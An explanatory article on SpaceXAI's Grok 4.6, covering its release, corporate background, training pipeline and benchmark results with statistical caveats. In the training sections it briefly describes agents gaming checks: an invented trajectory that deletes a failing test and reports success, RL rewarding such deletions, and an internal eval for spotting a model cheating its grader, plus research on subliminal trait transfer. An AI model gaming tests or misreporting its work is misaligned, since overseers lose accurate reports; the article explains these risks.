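# Grok 4.6: SpaceXAI's August 2026 model for long-running agents

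## The release of 12 August 2026 and the company behind it

Grok 4.6 is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. This lets it answer questions, write code and, with the right software around it, carry out programming and office work. SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, released it on 12 August 2026 together with Cursor, a company that makes a popular programming tool. Grok 4.6 came five weeks after Grok 4.5. Grok 4.7 followed forty days later, so SpaceXAI's August claims about Grok 4.6, most of them comparisons with rival models, quickly went out of date.

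SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) emphasised "long-running agents" and "more ambitious interactive and visual work". A long-running agent is a model that keeps working on one task through dozens or hundreds of steps without a person guiding each one. SpaceXAI's examples were researching a topic, analysing information, working across a codebase (all the files that make up a program) and turning an idea into a polished application. These are jobs for programmers, analysts and the firms that employ them. According to Axios' *Scoop*, SpaceXAI had already pitched Grok 4.5 more as a tool for coding and agent work than as a consumer chatbot. The ways to access Grok 4.6 on its first day suggest that it was aimed at the same customers.

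### Where people could use it on the first day

The model was immediately available in two programming tools. Cursor's assistant has helped programmers write and debug code since 2023, and Grok Build is SpaceXAI's own coding tool, which runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.6 is now Live!*, Cursor users could reach the model through the desktop program, the iOS app, the command line, agents running on remote machines, and a kit for developers who want to build Cursor's agents into their own software. Both tools doubled the amount of Grok 4.6 that subscribers could use in the first week.

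Developers who wanted neither tool could use the API, which lets their own programs send text to the model and receive replies. Prices started at $2 per million tokens sent and $6 per million tokens received, and a faster variant cost twice as much. SpaceXAI also offered the model through OpenRouter, Vercel and Cloudflare, whose gateways let developers use models from many makers through a single connection. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, added Grok 4.6 two days later, and the large cloud platforms began to list it the week after.

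At launch, SpaceXAI's list did not include the grok.com website, the social network X or the phone apps, where most people had encountered Grok. Grok 4.5 had reached all of them on 22 July, two weeks after its release, according to the dated list of announcements in SpaceXSI's *Grok Voice 3.0* (2026). (SpaceXAI adopted the name SpaceXSI in October.) The dated list runs to mid-October and has no matching entry for Grok 4.6. The chatbot's users may have received the new model without an announcement, or they may have gone straight to a later one.

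### One coding job, from request to finished change

Most of the terms people use to describe models like this one refer to parts of a single process. Suppose a developer runs an online shop that mistakenly applies each discount code twice. She opens Grok Build in the folder containing the shop's code and asks it to find the cause and fix it.

Her request reaches the model as tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. Tokens are often word fragments, and the provider bills by the number used. One sentence is perhaps twenty tokens. The model can only respond by producing more tokens, and cannot open a file or run a program by itself.

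Grok Build is a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, passes it results and decides when a run ends. Along with the developer's request, the harness sends the model a description of the available tools, such as tools for searching files, editing them and running commands. The model replies with a request to search for the word "discount". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the record, and sends the whole record back. The model then requests two of the files, and the cycle continues. A language model that uses tools in this way to work towards a goal over many steps is called an agent. Much of its behaviour depends on the harness, which determines what the tools are and how much of each result the model receives. SpaceXAI published the code of Grok Build's harness in July, so outsiders can inspect it.

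In the shop's code, the agent finds that the basket page subtracts the discount and the checkout page subtracts it again. It writes a small test that reproduces the fault, runs it and confirms that it fails. Then it deletes the second subtraction and reruns the test, which now passes. A careful agent then runs all the shop's other tests. One fails because the page that prints receipts relied on the deleted line. The agent fixes that too, then writes a short summary without requesting another tool, which the harness treats as the end of the run. The developer reads the change and accepts it. The full record of the run, with the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, is called the trajectory.

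How careful the agent is depends partly on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model can write out before each action. At low effort it might delete the line at once without considering the receipts. At high effort it might first look for every page that uses the line, which uses more tokens and takes longer. Grok 4.6 has four levels: low, medium, high and extra high (usually written xhigh), the last of which is new in this version. The setting matters when reading comparisons, because SpaceXAI's launch table shows Grok 4.6 at high effort beside rivals at a level their makers call max.

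The model keeps nothing from one step to the next, so the harness sends it the whole record each time, and the record grows with every step. In an invented but plausible example, the record starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each step, reaching 70,000 after thirty steps. By then the model has read 1.17 million tokens in total, starting with 10,000 at the first step and 12,000 at the second, and rising to 68,000 at the thirtieth. Providers usually charge less for cached input, the part they have processed before. The record also has to fit inside the context window, the most text that a model can take into account at once. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* gives a limit of 524,288 tokens, about seven times what the discount job needs. A job that runs for many hours can still fill the window, and then the harness has to shorten the record or drop parts of it, which may lose something the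 agent needs later.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks like this one, with a rule for scoring them, so that different models are tested on the same work. The discount fault could be one task. The agent would get the broken code and the developer's request, and its finished change would have to pass a set of tests it never sees. The score would be the share of tasks on which the change passes. For work with no single right answer, such as a written report, benchmark makers often have judges compare two models' results and calculate a rating from the wins and losses. Both kinds of score apply to a model in a particular harness at a particular effort, and the same model may score quite differently in another harness.

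### How xAI became SpaceXAI

Musk's company xAI announced the first Grok in November 2023 and bought the social network X in 2025. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI. Scientific American's *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI* describes the deal as bringing Musk's rockets, the Starlink satellite internet service, X and Grok into one company. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to Fortune's *Musk merges SpaceX, xAI ahead of potential IPO* (2026). Musk justified the deal by arguing that power plants on Earth could not meet AI's demand for electricity and that data centres would have to move into orbit.

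The combined company listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 12 June, according to KSL's *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*. It raised $75 billion, the most any company had ever raised in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) puts the company's value after the listing at $2.1 trillion.

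The name change took longer. Musk had revealed "SpaceXAI" in May, but xAI officially adopted it only on 6 July, two days before Grok 4.5 came out. On 4 October, Musk said that the unit would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for people to say "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Readers who look up Grok 4.6 will therefore find its developer called xAI, SpaceXAI or SpaceXSI. The company's website now uses SpaceXSI even in announcements dated as early as May 2026.

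The purchase of Cursor is harder to date from press reports. In April, SpaceX said it had the right either to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it, according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). In June, days after its stock listing, SpaceX announced an all-stock deal to buy Cursor for $60 billion and told regulators it expected to close in the third quarter. Some reporters treated the June agreement as the purchase itself. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) and Hall's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* both date SpaceXAI's purchase to June. But in July, Peers called Cursor a "soon-to-be subsidiary" in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*.

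Cursor was still a separate company when Grok 4.6 was released on 12 August 2026. SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor took effect on 14 August, according to a regulatory filing cited by both Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) and The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. In its post announcing the completion, Cursor described Grok 4.6 as the model "which we released Wednesday", meaning 12 August.

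The partnership behind the model matters more for judging it than the exact date does. SpaceXAI and Cursor had worked together on training since April, and they released Grok 4.6 jointly. One of the benchmarks in the launch table, CursorBench, is Cursor's own. It may be a good test, but it was not an independent one, whether the result dates from before or after 14 August.

SpaceX had commercial reasons to pay so much. Its AI unit had won few business customers and had gone through job cuts and restructurings, while Cursor had a large following among professional programmers. Cursor gained access to SpaceX's AI chips. SpaceX also rents computing capacity to its competitors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed in May to pay it close to $45 billion, roughly $15 billion a year, and Google has a similar arrangement. Axios noted in July that SpaceXAI had trained Grok 4.5 on the same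 capacity it was leasing out, and that it might eventually have to choose between using that capacity for its own models and renting it to others.

### Where Grok 4.6 stands among other models

Grok 4.6 belongs to a series that began with Grok 4 in July 2025. The company's list of announcements omits the versions between Grok 4.1 (November 2025) and Grok 4.5, including Grok 4.3. It dates Grok 4.5 to 16 July 2026, but Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026) and Axios reported the launch on 8 July, so the list's date looks like a mistake or a later re-posting.

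In August, SpaceXAI compared Grok 4.6 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol was the flagship of a model family that OpenAI opened to the general public in July, after a limited release at the Trump administration's request. Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine benchmarks, one point behind Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also ranked above Grok 4.6 on the index, but SpaceXAI's launch table included only Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked below Grok 4.6.

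Tying OpenAI's flagship was a large step up for a developer long in the second tier, and Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* treated it as one. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Axios that he still would not say SpaceX had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies had stronger, unreleased models.

Musk was already saying that the next version, Grok 4.7, should arrive in three to four weeks, and he predicted that it would "exceed all current models". It took almost six weeks. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the launch on 21 September. The new model had a larger base and a longer training run than Grok 4.6, at the same price and speed. Musk's prediction about performance was only partly right. On the seven benchmarks in Cursor's page on the model, *Grok 4.7 の紹介*, Grok 4.7 beat GPT-5.6 Sol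 on five and lost on two. Against Fable 5.1, a newer Anthropic model, it won three and lost four.

Grok 4.8 was still unreleased in early December. Musk said on 10 November that it had entered reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). At the end of November, Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) said it was reportedly in beta testing, with no release date. On 6 December, Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026) described a teaser image with a pale "9" in one corner, which an X user had read as a hint at 9 December, but the company had confirmed nothing. Musk reportedly answered "Not as good" when asked how Grok 4.8 compared with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

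The models that competed with Grok 4.6 in August also have successors. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

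## How Grok 4.6 was trained from Grok 4.5

SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.6 in four stages: pretraining, supplemental training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each stage changes the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine what token the model produces next. Grok 4.5 wrote the examples of good work that Grok 4.6 learned to imitate during supervised fine-tuning.

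SpaceXAI has published little about how it trained Grok 4.6. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company's document on the model's training, capabilities and safety tests, covers training in three short paragraphs out of roughly forty pages. SpaceXAI and Cursor gave more detail about Grok 4.5, and research on smaller models shows how the same methods work.

### Pretraining: a base shared with Grok 4.5

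In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token in an enormous amount of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The model picks up grammar, facts and programming languages this way, but it does not yet reliably follow instructions.

SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.6 on public data, data it generated itself and data it had secured the rights to use. The pretraining data stop in January 2026, the same cutoff that SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives for the earlier model. Both models belong to SpaceXAI's "1.5T-scale model family". The T almost certainly stands for trillion parameters, because Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* reports that Musk announced a base model of that size, trained partly on Cursor data, to follow one with 0.5 trillion. According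 to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the design is a mixture of experts, in which only some parts of the network process each token, so the model takes much less computation to run than its total size suggests.

The shared family and cutoff strongly suggest that SpaceXAI did not repeat the pretraining, and the five weeks between releases would have left little time for it. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, the next new base model came with Grok 4.7. If Grok 4.6 did reuse Grok 4.5's base model, any gains over Grok 4.5 came from the later stages of training.

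### Supplemental training and Cursor's data

Supplemental training is SpaceXAI's name for further training between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model still predicts the next token, but on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text, which strengthens particular knowledge and skills. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI used the more common term "midtraining".

The run for Grok 4.6 was longer. SpaceXAI combined engineering texts with model-generated data curated for reasoning and advanced technical concepts, some of it generated as late as June 2026. It also improved the optimizer, the algorithm that sets how much each weight changes after a batch of predictions. SpaceXAI has not disclosed whether the run began from the pretrained base or from a later version of Grok 4.5.

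This stage also included anonymised records of people working in Cursor. Cursor said that the data for Grok 4.5 amounted to trillions of tokens and covered both existing software and exchanges between developers and coding agents. Such records are valuable because they can show the request, the first wrong attempt, the error message and the correction. That sequence is much closer to what an agent has to do than finished code alone.

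Cursor does not train on customers' data if they turn on Privacy Mode, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. If they turn it off, Cursor may store their code, prompts and editor actions and train models on them. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, found the same wording on 9 September 2026. SpaceXAI has not explained how it anonymised the records. Account names are easy to remove, but source code can itself contain people's names, internal addresses and passwords.

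Two disputes about this data bear on Grok 4.6. The first is over an old snapshot of Cursor's own codebase. Cursor disclosed that the snapshot had accidentally been included in Grok 4.5's training and had given the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor removed it for future models but did not say at which stage of training it had been included. If that was pretraining, a later model on the same base would still carry its effects.

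The second concerns rivals' models, which Cursor's customers can also use. The research firm IDC (2026) warned that outputs from OpenAI's models could become valuable training data for Grok. OpenAI announced on 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), that it would end its contract with Cursor, and proposed to cut off access on 12 November. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service.

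### Supervised fine-tuning: generate, check and keep

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a text predictor into a model that behaves like an assistant or an agent. The training program shows the model complete examples of good work and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write the same thing. For an agent, each example is a whole trajectory.

People can write such examples, but this is slow and expensive. SpaceXAI instead used Grok 4.5 to "regenerate" the trajectories across reasoning efforts, harnesses and subjects, including science, software and office work, then filtered out problematic ones with "model-based checks". The variety matters because a model trained only on high-effort runs in one harness might write too much at low effort or misuse another harness's tools.

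Grok 4.6 could surpass the teacher it copied largely because the filter kept only successful attempts. Grok 4.5 sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the same task, so a student that sees only the successes can learn to do reliably what its teacher did occasionally. Grok 4.6 had also received more supplemental training before this stage.

In the six invented runs below, Grok 4.5 tries to repair the online shop that applies each discount twice. A checking model reads each trajectory and gives a verdict, with a lot of weight on whether the shop's tests pass.

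| Run | What the agent did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deleted the second subtraction, ran all the tests and repaired the receipt page | Keep |
| 2 | Searched the same files in a loop until it ran out of tokens | Drop |
| 3 | Deleted the test that failed and reported success | Drop |
| 4 | Found and deleted the right line, broke the receipt page and stopped | Drop |
| 5 | Left both subtractions in place and added the discount back at the end | Keep |
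| 6 | Made the right repair and also rewrote three unrelated files | Keep |

Run 5 gives the wrong price for percentage codes. With a £5 voucher on a £100 basket, the price drops to £95 and then £90, and adding £5 back gives the correct £95. With a 10% code, the price drops to £90 and then £81, and adding back 10% of £81 gives £89.10 instead of £90. If the shop's tests cover only fixed vouchers, run 5 passes them all, and the student learns from it exactly as it learns from run 1. Run 6 has a milder fault, since it teaches the student to make changes nobody requested.

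The filter also discards useful material, such as the correct diagnosis in run 4. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to judge each step instead of the whole run. It kept the wrong steps in the record as context for the agent's recovery, but did not train the student to imitate them. Judging step by step added 3.7 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, compared with 2.4 points for dropping failed runs entirely.

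Simple rules can catch runs like the second. *RubricEM* (2026) rejected trajectories with no final answer, no tool use, or tool errors in two consecutive rounds. A missing final answer was the most common failure, even though the teacher, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, is a strong model. Subtler faults need a judge, which is harder to check than a rule. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a model judge rejected 1,542 trajectories and kept 2,871. A second model reviewed 100 of the trajectories and reached the same verdict on 91. This suggests that the verdicts are consistent, but both models could still be wrong, as they might well be about run 5.

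Filtering seems to help, though how much depends on the tasks. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compared training on all of a teacher's runs with training on only those that passed a check. On simpler tasks the scores were almost the same, 56.0 and 56.4. On harder tasks, training on the filtered runs gave 55.4 with half the data, against 53.2 for all the runs, but each score has a reported spread of two to three points, so the gap isn't conclusive.

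The most worrying errors are those that the teacher and the judge share. SpaceXAI has not named the model it used for checking. If that was Grok 4.5 or a closely related model, it may have approved the same mistakes it tends to make. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that using one model as both author and judge can amplify its biases.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mathematically analyzes a simple case in which a model estimates an unknown set of numbers, generates data from its current estimate, and retrains on whatever a verifier accepts. The verifier has its own estimate of the numbers, *c*. It accepts a data point (*x*, *y*) when *y* is close enough to its prediction, *x*·*c*, that |*y* − *x*·*c*| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + *s*, where *r* sets how lenient the verifier is and *s* allows for noise. This filtering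 removes random error at first, so the model improves. Over many rounds, however, the model's estimate moves to *c*, whether or not *c* is correct, and a stricter verifier changes only how fast this happens.

Their experiments fit the theory. An image generator that started with 500 pictures of handwritten digits and retrained on its own filtered output for 40 rounds produced digits that looked comparable to those from a generator trained on all 60,000. Without the filter, its output degraded badly. SpaceXAI describes a single round from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, with other data mixed in and reinforcement learning afterward, so the early gains are more relevant to Grok 4.6 than the eventual drift. The drift would matter more if each new Grok learned from the one before.

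A filter may also miss traits that no single trajectory reveals. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, have it write something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers, and train a student model on the result. The student sometimes becomes fond of cats too. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), this happens most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model, as Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 probably do. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that it can also happen between models with different architectures and training data. The effect is contested. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Nobody has published a test for subliminal learning on Grok.

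### Reinforcement learning in working environments

A model that learns by imitation is limited by what its teacher managed to do. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and the training program rewards those that score well. Each attempt takes place in an environment made up of a task, a workspace with tools, and a grader.

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes the whole sequence in unusual detail for an open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Before this training, the model solved 11% of SWE-bench Verified and often failed because it formatted its commands badly. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 7,249 programming tasks, kept the 6,548 runs that passed the tests (about one in eleven), and fine-tuned the model on them. This raised its score to 20%, and RL then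 raised it to 39%.

In their RL stage, the model again made ten attempts at each problem. A repair that passed the tests earned 1 and any other earned 0, with a penalty for taking too many steps. The program then scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose three of ten attempts pass and none is too long. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each success scores about +1.53 and each failure about −0.65. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If instead all ten pass or all ten fail, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

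That is one reason developers keep needing harder tasks. For Grok 4.5, Cursor had to design many problems that even the leading models failed. Engineers specified a problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of AI agents then built, tested and refined the environment. Cursor claims that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) mentions hundreds of thousands of RL tasks, and runs that lasted many hours. Training continued on other runs while the slow ones finished.

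For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI lists office work, general coding and purpose-built environments for three specialities. It has not described their graders, but the work itself suggests how they might operate:

- Kernel optimisation means speeding up kernels, the small programs that carry out mathematical operations on an AI chip. A grader can compare the new kernel's output with the old one's and time both.
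- In web development, a program can click the buttons and check what happens. Whether the page looks good is a matter for a person or another model.
- In computer-aided design, software can measure whether a part has the right shape and dimensions, though a measured shape may still be a poor design.

SpaceXAI says it used both human and synthetic reward signals. The quality of those signals is critical because RL reinforces whatever scores well. For example, an agent that gets full marks by deleting a failing test will do it more often. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) showed that, for programming problems, RL with an existing set of weaker tests made a model worse overall, while RL with more thorough tests made it better.

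### What SpaceXAI has not disclosed

SpaceXAI has not published how much computing power it used for Grok 4.6. It trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips but did not say for how many hours, and the chip count does not cover the additional training for Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI also has not published the length of the supplemental run, the share of synthetic data, the number of trajectories that Grok 4.5 generated, the fraction that failed the checks, or the RL algorithm.

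The lack of scores between training stages is a bigger obstacle to understanding the model. Golubev and colleagues measured their model after each step, which showed that RL contributed more than fine-tuning. SpaceXAI says only that the SFT checkpoint, the version of the weights saved after fine-tuning, showed "strong performance and improved behavior". Grok 4.6 did much better than Grok 4.5 on several coding benchmarks, and SpaceXAI noticed it checking its own work more on long runs. But nobody outside the company can tell whether these improvements came from the supplemental data, the new trajectories or RL.

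### An earlier checkpoint speeds up its own service

Before the release, SpaceXAI assigned an earlier checkpoint of Grok 4.6 to speed up the software that runs Grok's chat service. The agent could experiment freely, but it had to verify that a change made the whole system faster before opening a pull request, a formal proposal to change the code.

In five hours it worked through 297 possible optimisations to the model's internal calculations, the scheduling of kernels and the communication between chips. It discarded those that did not measurably improve the whole system, including several that had looked good when it timed one operation in isolation. It opened seven pull requests, and three of the changes now run in the live service.

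SpaceXAI reports that the three changes together raised throughput by 3.1% in prefill, when the model processes its input, and by 1.5% in decode, when it generates its reply. These gains are small, but they apply to every conversation. A company that needed 10,000 chips for decoding would need about 150 fewer.

This is better evidence of useful work than a benchmark score because SpaceXAI adopted the changes, but it is only one run, which the company chose to report. SpaceXAI does not give the computing cost, the amount of human review, the reason it did not deploy the other four changes, or what an engineer would have found in the same time. The run is good evidence that the model can do this kind of work, but it doesn't support a reliable estimate of how much the model speeds up AI research.

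### Three internal tests of AI research work

SpaceXAI also tested the finished model on three private benchmarks of the work involved in building AI systems.

The MTS Eval contains 29 tasks from the daily work of SpaceXAI's engineers, such as finding out whether a model in training is cheating its grader, auditing training data and repairing training infrastructure. In InferenceEval, an agent must reimplement a past change to the company's serving software without being able to check the results. Hidden tests examine the change, and its test score falls to zero if it fails when connected to the rest of the system. The task in KernelBenchInternal is to produce faster kernels, which are scored on correctness and speed.

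| Model | MTS Eval | InferenceEval | KernelBenchInternal v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 61.1% | 46.9% | 37.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 57.1% | 41.3% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 43.0% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.8% | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1% | 44.1% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.9% | 34.0% |
| Kimi K3 | not reported | 39.8% | 41.0% |

The comparison between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 is the most trustworthy part because both models took the same three tests in the same harness at the same effort. Grok 4.6 did better on all three, but its four-point gain on the MTS Eval is slim. The eval has 29 tasks worth about 3.4 points each, so the gain amounts to little more than one extra task.

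Comparisons with rivals are weaker because SpaceXAI wrote the tasks and ran every model in its own Grok Build harness, which it had good reason to use in training Grok. Competitors are unlikely to have seen the answers, since the code is private. But SpaceXAI also trains on internally generated data, and it has not explained how it kept the test material out. Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model in its launch table, is missing from all three tests without explanation.

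The kernel results are the least flattering to Grok 4.6, which finished almost eleven points behind Claude Opus 5. SpaceXAI deserves some credit for publishing them. They also show the model's largest gain over Grok 4.5, 7.5 points, in a skill for which SpaceXAI had built RL environments, so the training may well have worked as intended. An outside group would have to test the model on other kinds of kernel to find out how far the improvement extends beyond those it was trained on.

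## Coding tests: what improved over Grok 4.5

Grok 4.6 scored higher than Grok 4.5 on all six coding benchmarks in SpaceXAI's model card. Two of the gains are large, at 10 and 12 points. The other four are between 2.5 and 5 points, small enough that chance could explain part of them. The smallest gain was on the benchmark with the longest tasks, even though SpaceXAI promoted the model for long-running work.

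The organisations listed in the table's second column ran the tests, and SpaceXAI collected the results. Both Grok models ran at high effort, and the competing models ran at max effort.

| Benchmark | Run by | Harness for Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Gain (points) | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | Cursor | Cursor | 66.7% | 69.9% | 3.2 | Claude Fable 5, 70.5% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | Cognition | Grok Build | 56.6% | 61.3% | 4.7 | Claude Fable 5, 64.9% |
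| DeepSWE 1.1 | Datacurve | mini-swe-agent | 54.0% | 65.9% | 11.9 | Claude Opus 5, 74.0% |
| APEX-SWE | Mercor | Terminus-2 | 53.6% | 56.4% | 2.8 | Claude Opus 5, 63.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Harbor | Grok Build | 15.7% | 26.0% | 10.3 | Claude Opus 5, 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon 1.1 | Abundant AI | Grok Build | 29.4% | 31.9% | 2.5 | Claude Opus 5, 50.0% |

SpaceXAI's launch table leaves out both Grok 4.6's strongest rival, Claude Opus 5, and the test on which Grok 4.6 improved least over Grok 4.5, SWE-Marathon. The model card includes both.

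### CursorBench and FrontierCode: changes to existing code

CursorBench is the closest of the six to everyday use of a coding assistant. According to Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, the tasks come from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers. A tool traces finished code back to the request that produced it, so each task has a real request and a known good answer. The requests are short and often vague. Because a vague request can have many right answers, Cursor uses other agents as graders.

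Cursor's benchmark first tested edits, bug fixes and refactors (reorganising code without changing what it does). Cursor later added planning, code review and bug finding, then instruction following and advanced tool use in version 3.2. Grok 4.6 finished just behind Claude Fable 5 at high effort. At xhigh it scored 70.8%, ahead of every other model Cursor tested.

FrontierCode is stricter because it measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation group METR, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected many that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

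*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains how Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to close that gap. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. Automatic tests check that a change works and breaks nothing. Further checks cover its style, its size and the quality of any tests the agent wrote. A change that fails any requirement marked as a blocker scores zero, and any other change earns a weighted share of the marks. Cognition runs each model five times and averages the scores.

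One task shows how strict this can be. The agent must write a small function that prints warnings and then use it for every warning in the program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changes where the function sends its output, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution failed.

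Grok 4.6 trails Claude Fable 5 on FrontierCode by 2.3 or 3.6 points, depending on which of SpaceXAI's two published scores for Fable 5 is used: 63.6% in the announcement or 64.9% in the model card. The card also lists Claude Opus 5 at 63.6%, so SpaceXAI may have copied that score into the announcement by mistake. Readers can't check Fable 5's score on Cognition's leaderboard because it now shows version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Epoch AI's own chart of version 1.1 covers only the 100 hardest tasks, and Cognition's launch post covers the original version, on which Opus 4.8 scored 51.8%, compared with 59.6% on version 1.1.

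### How much of a gain could be luck

The benchmark's 150 tasks are a sample, so with a different 150 of the same kind, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 would have scored somewhat differently and the gap between them would have changed. The likely size of that change, called the standard error, is easy to estimate with some simplifying assumptions.

If the 150 tasks are a random sample of such jobs and each is scored pass or fail, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Grok 4.6 this is √(0.613 × 0.387/150), or about 4.0 points. Grok 4.5's is also about 4.0.

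If the two models had taken different sets of tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be √(4.0² + 4.0²), or about 5.7 points. The 95% range, which is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would run from about −6 to +16 points, so a gain of 4.7 points would be weak evidence of improvement.

But both models took the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, which cancels some of the luck. If *r* is the correlation between the two models' results across tasks, the error shrinks to roughly 5.7 × √(1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.7, which is a guess, the error is 3.1 points and the range runs from about −1 to +11. The whole range would lie above zero only if *r* exceeded about 0.82.

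These figures probably overstate the error, because FrontierCode gives partial marks and averages five runs, both of which reduce the spread. Cognition could calculate the actual error from its task-by-task scores. Grok 4.6 is probably better than Grok 4.5 on this kind of work, but without those scores the 4.7-point gain does not prove it. Its 0.7-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test, equal to about one task in 150, is too small to rank the two models.

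Grok 4.6's lead on all six tests is stronger evidence of improvement than any of the small gains alone. If the two models were equally good and the tests were independent, Grok 4.6 would lead on all six only one time in 64. SpaceXAI chose which tests to publish, though, so the real chance is higher.

### Larger gains on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench

The 11.9-point gain on DeepSWE is much harder to attribute to luck. The benchmark has 113 programming tasks set in active open-source projects. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* reports that the tasks were written from scratch and that the checking programs, which the agent never sees, were written by hand. Most older benchmarks reuse bugs that a project has already fixed, so a model may have seen the answers in training.

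Each model attempts the full set four times, and running out of time or context counts as a failure, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4.6 solved an average of about 13 more tasks per attempt than Grok 4.5. The standard error, calculated as for FrontierCode with the same guess about correlation, is 3.5 points, less than a third of the gain. Grok 4.5 was level with Claude Sonnet 5. Grok 4.6 came within about three points of Kimi K3 and eight of Claude Opus 5. Raising the effort to xhigh added only 1.1 points.

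Terminal-Bench 3.0, a harder successor to Terminal-Bench 2.1, gives an agent a command line and a task to complete. Besides programming, its subjects include finance, accounting, mathematics and science (Shaw, 2026, *Terminal-Bench 3.0*). An automatic check passes or fails each run.

Grok 4.6's success rate was 26.0%, two thirds higher than Grok 4.5's 15.7%. It was also higher than Claude Opus 4.8's 21.1%, but far below Opus 5's. The Terminal-Bench team's launch charts show about 370 runs each for two of the rivals. If Harbor ran each Grok model as often, Grok 4.6 succeeded about 38 more times than Grok 4.5.

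At the time, Shaw labelled the benchmark an alpha version whose tasks would keep changing. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks and repaired 19, some of which had unclear instructions or gave inconsistent results. Both Grok models were presumably tested on the same flawed tasks, in which case the flaws would distort each model's score more than the difference between the two scores.

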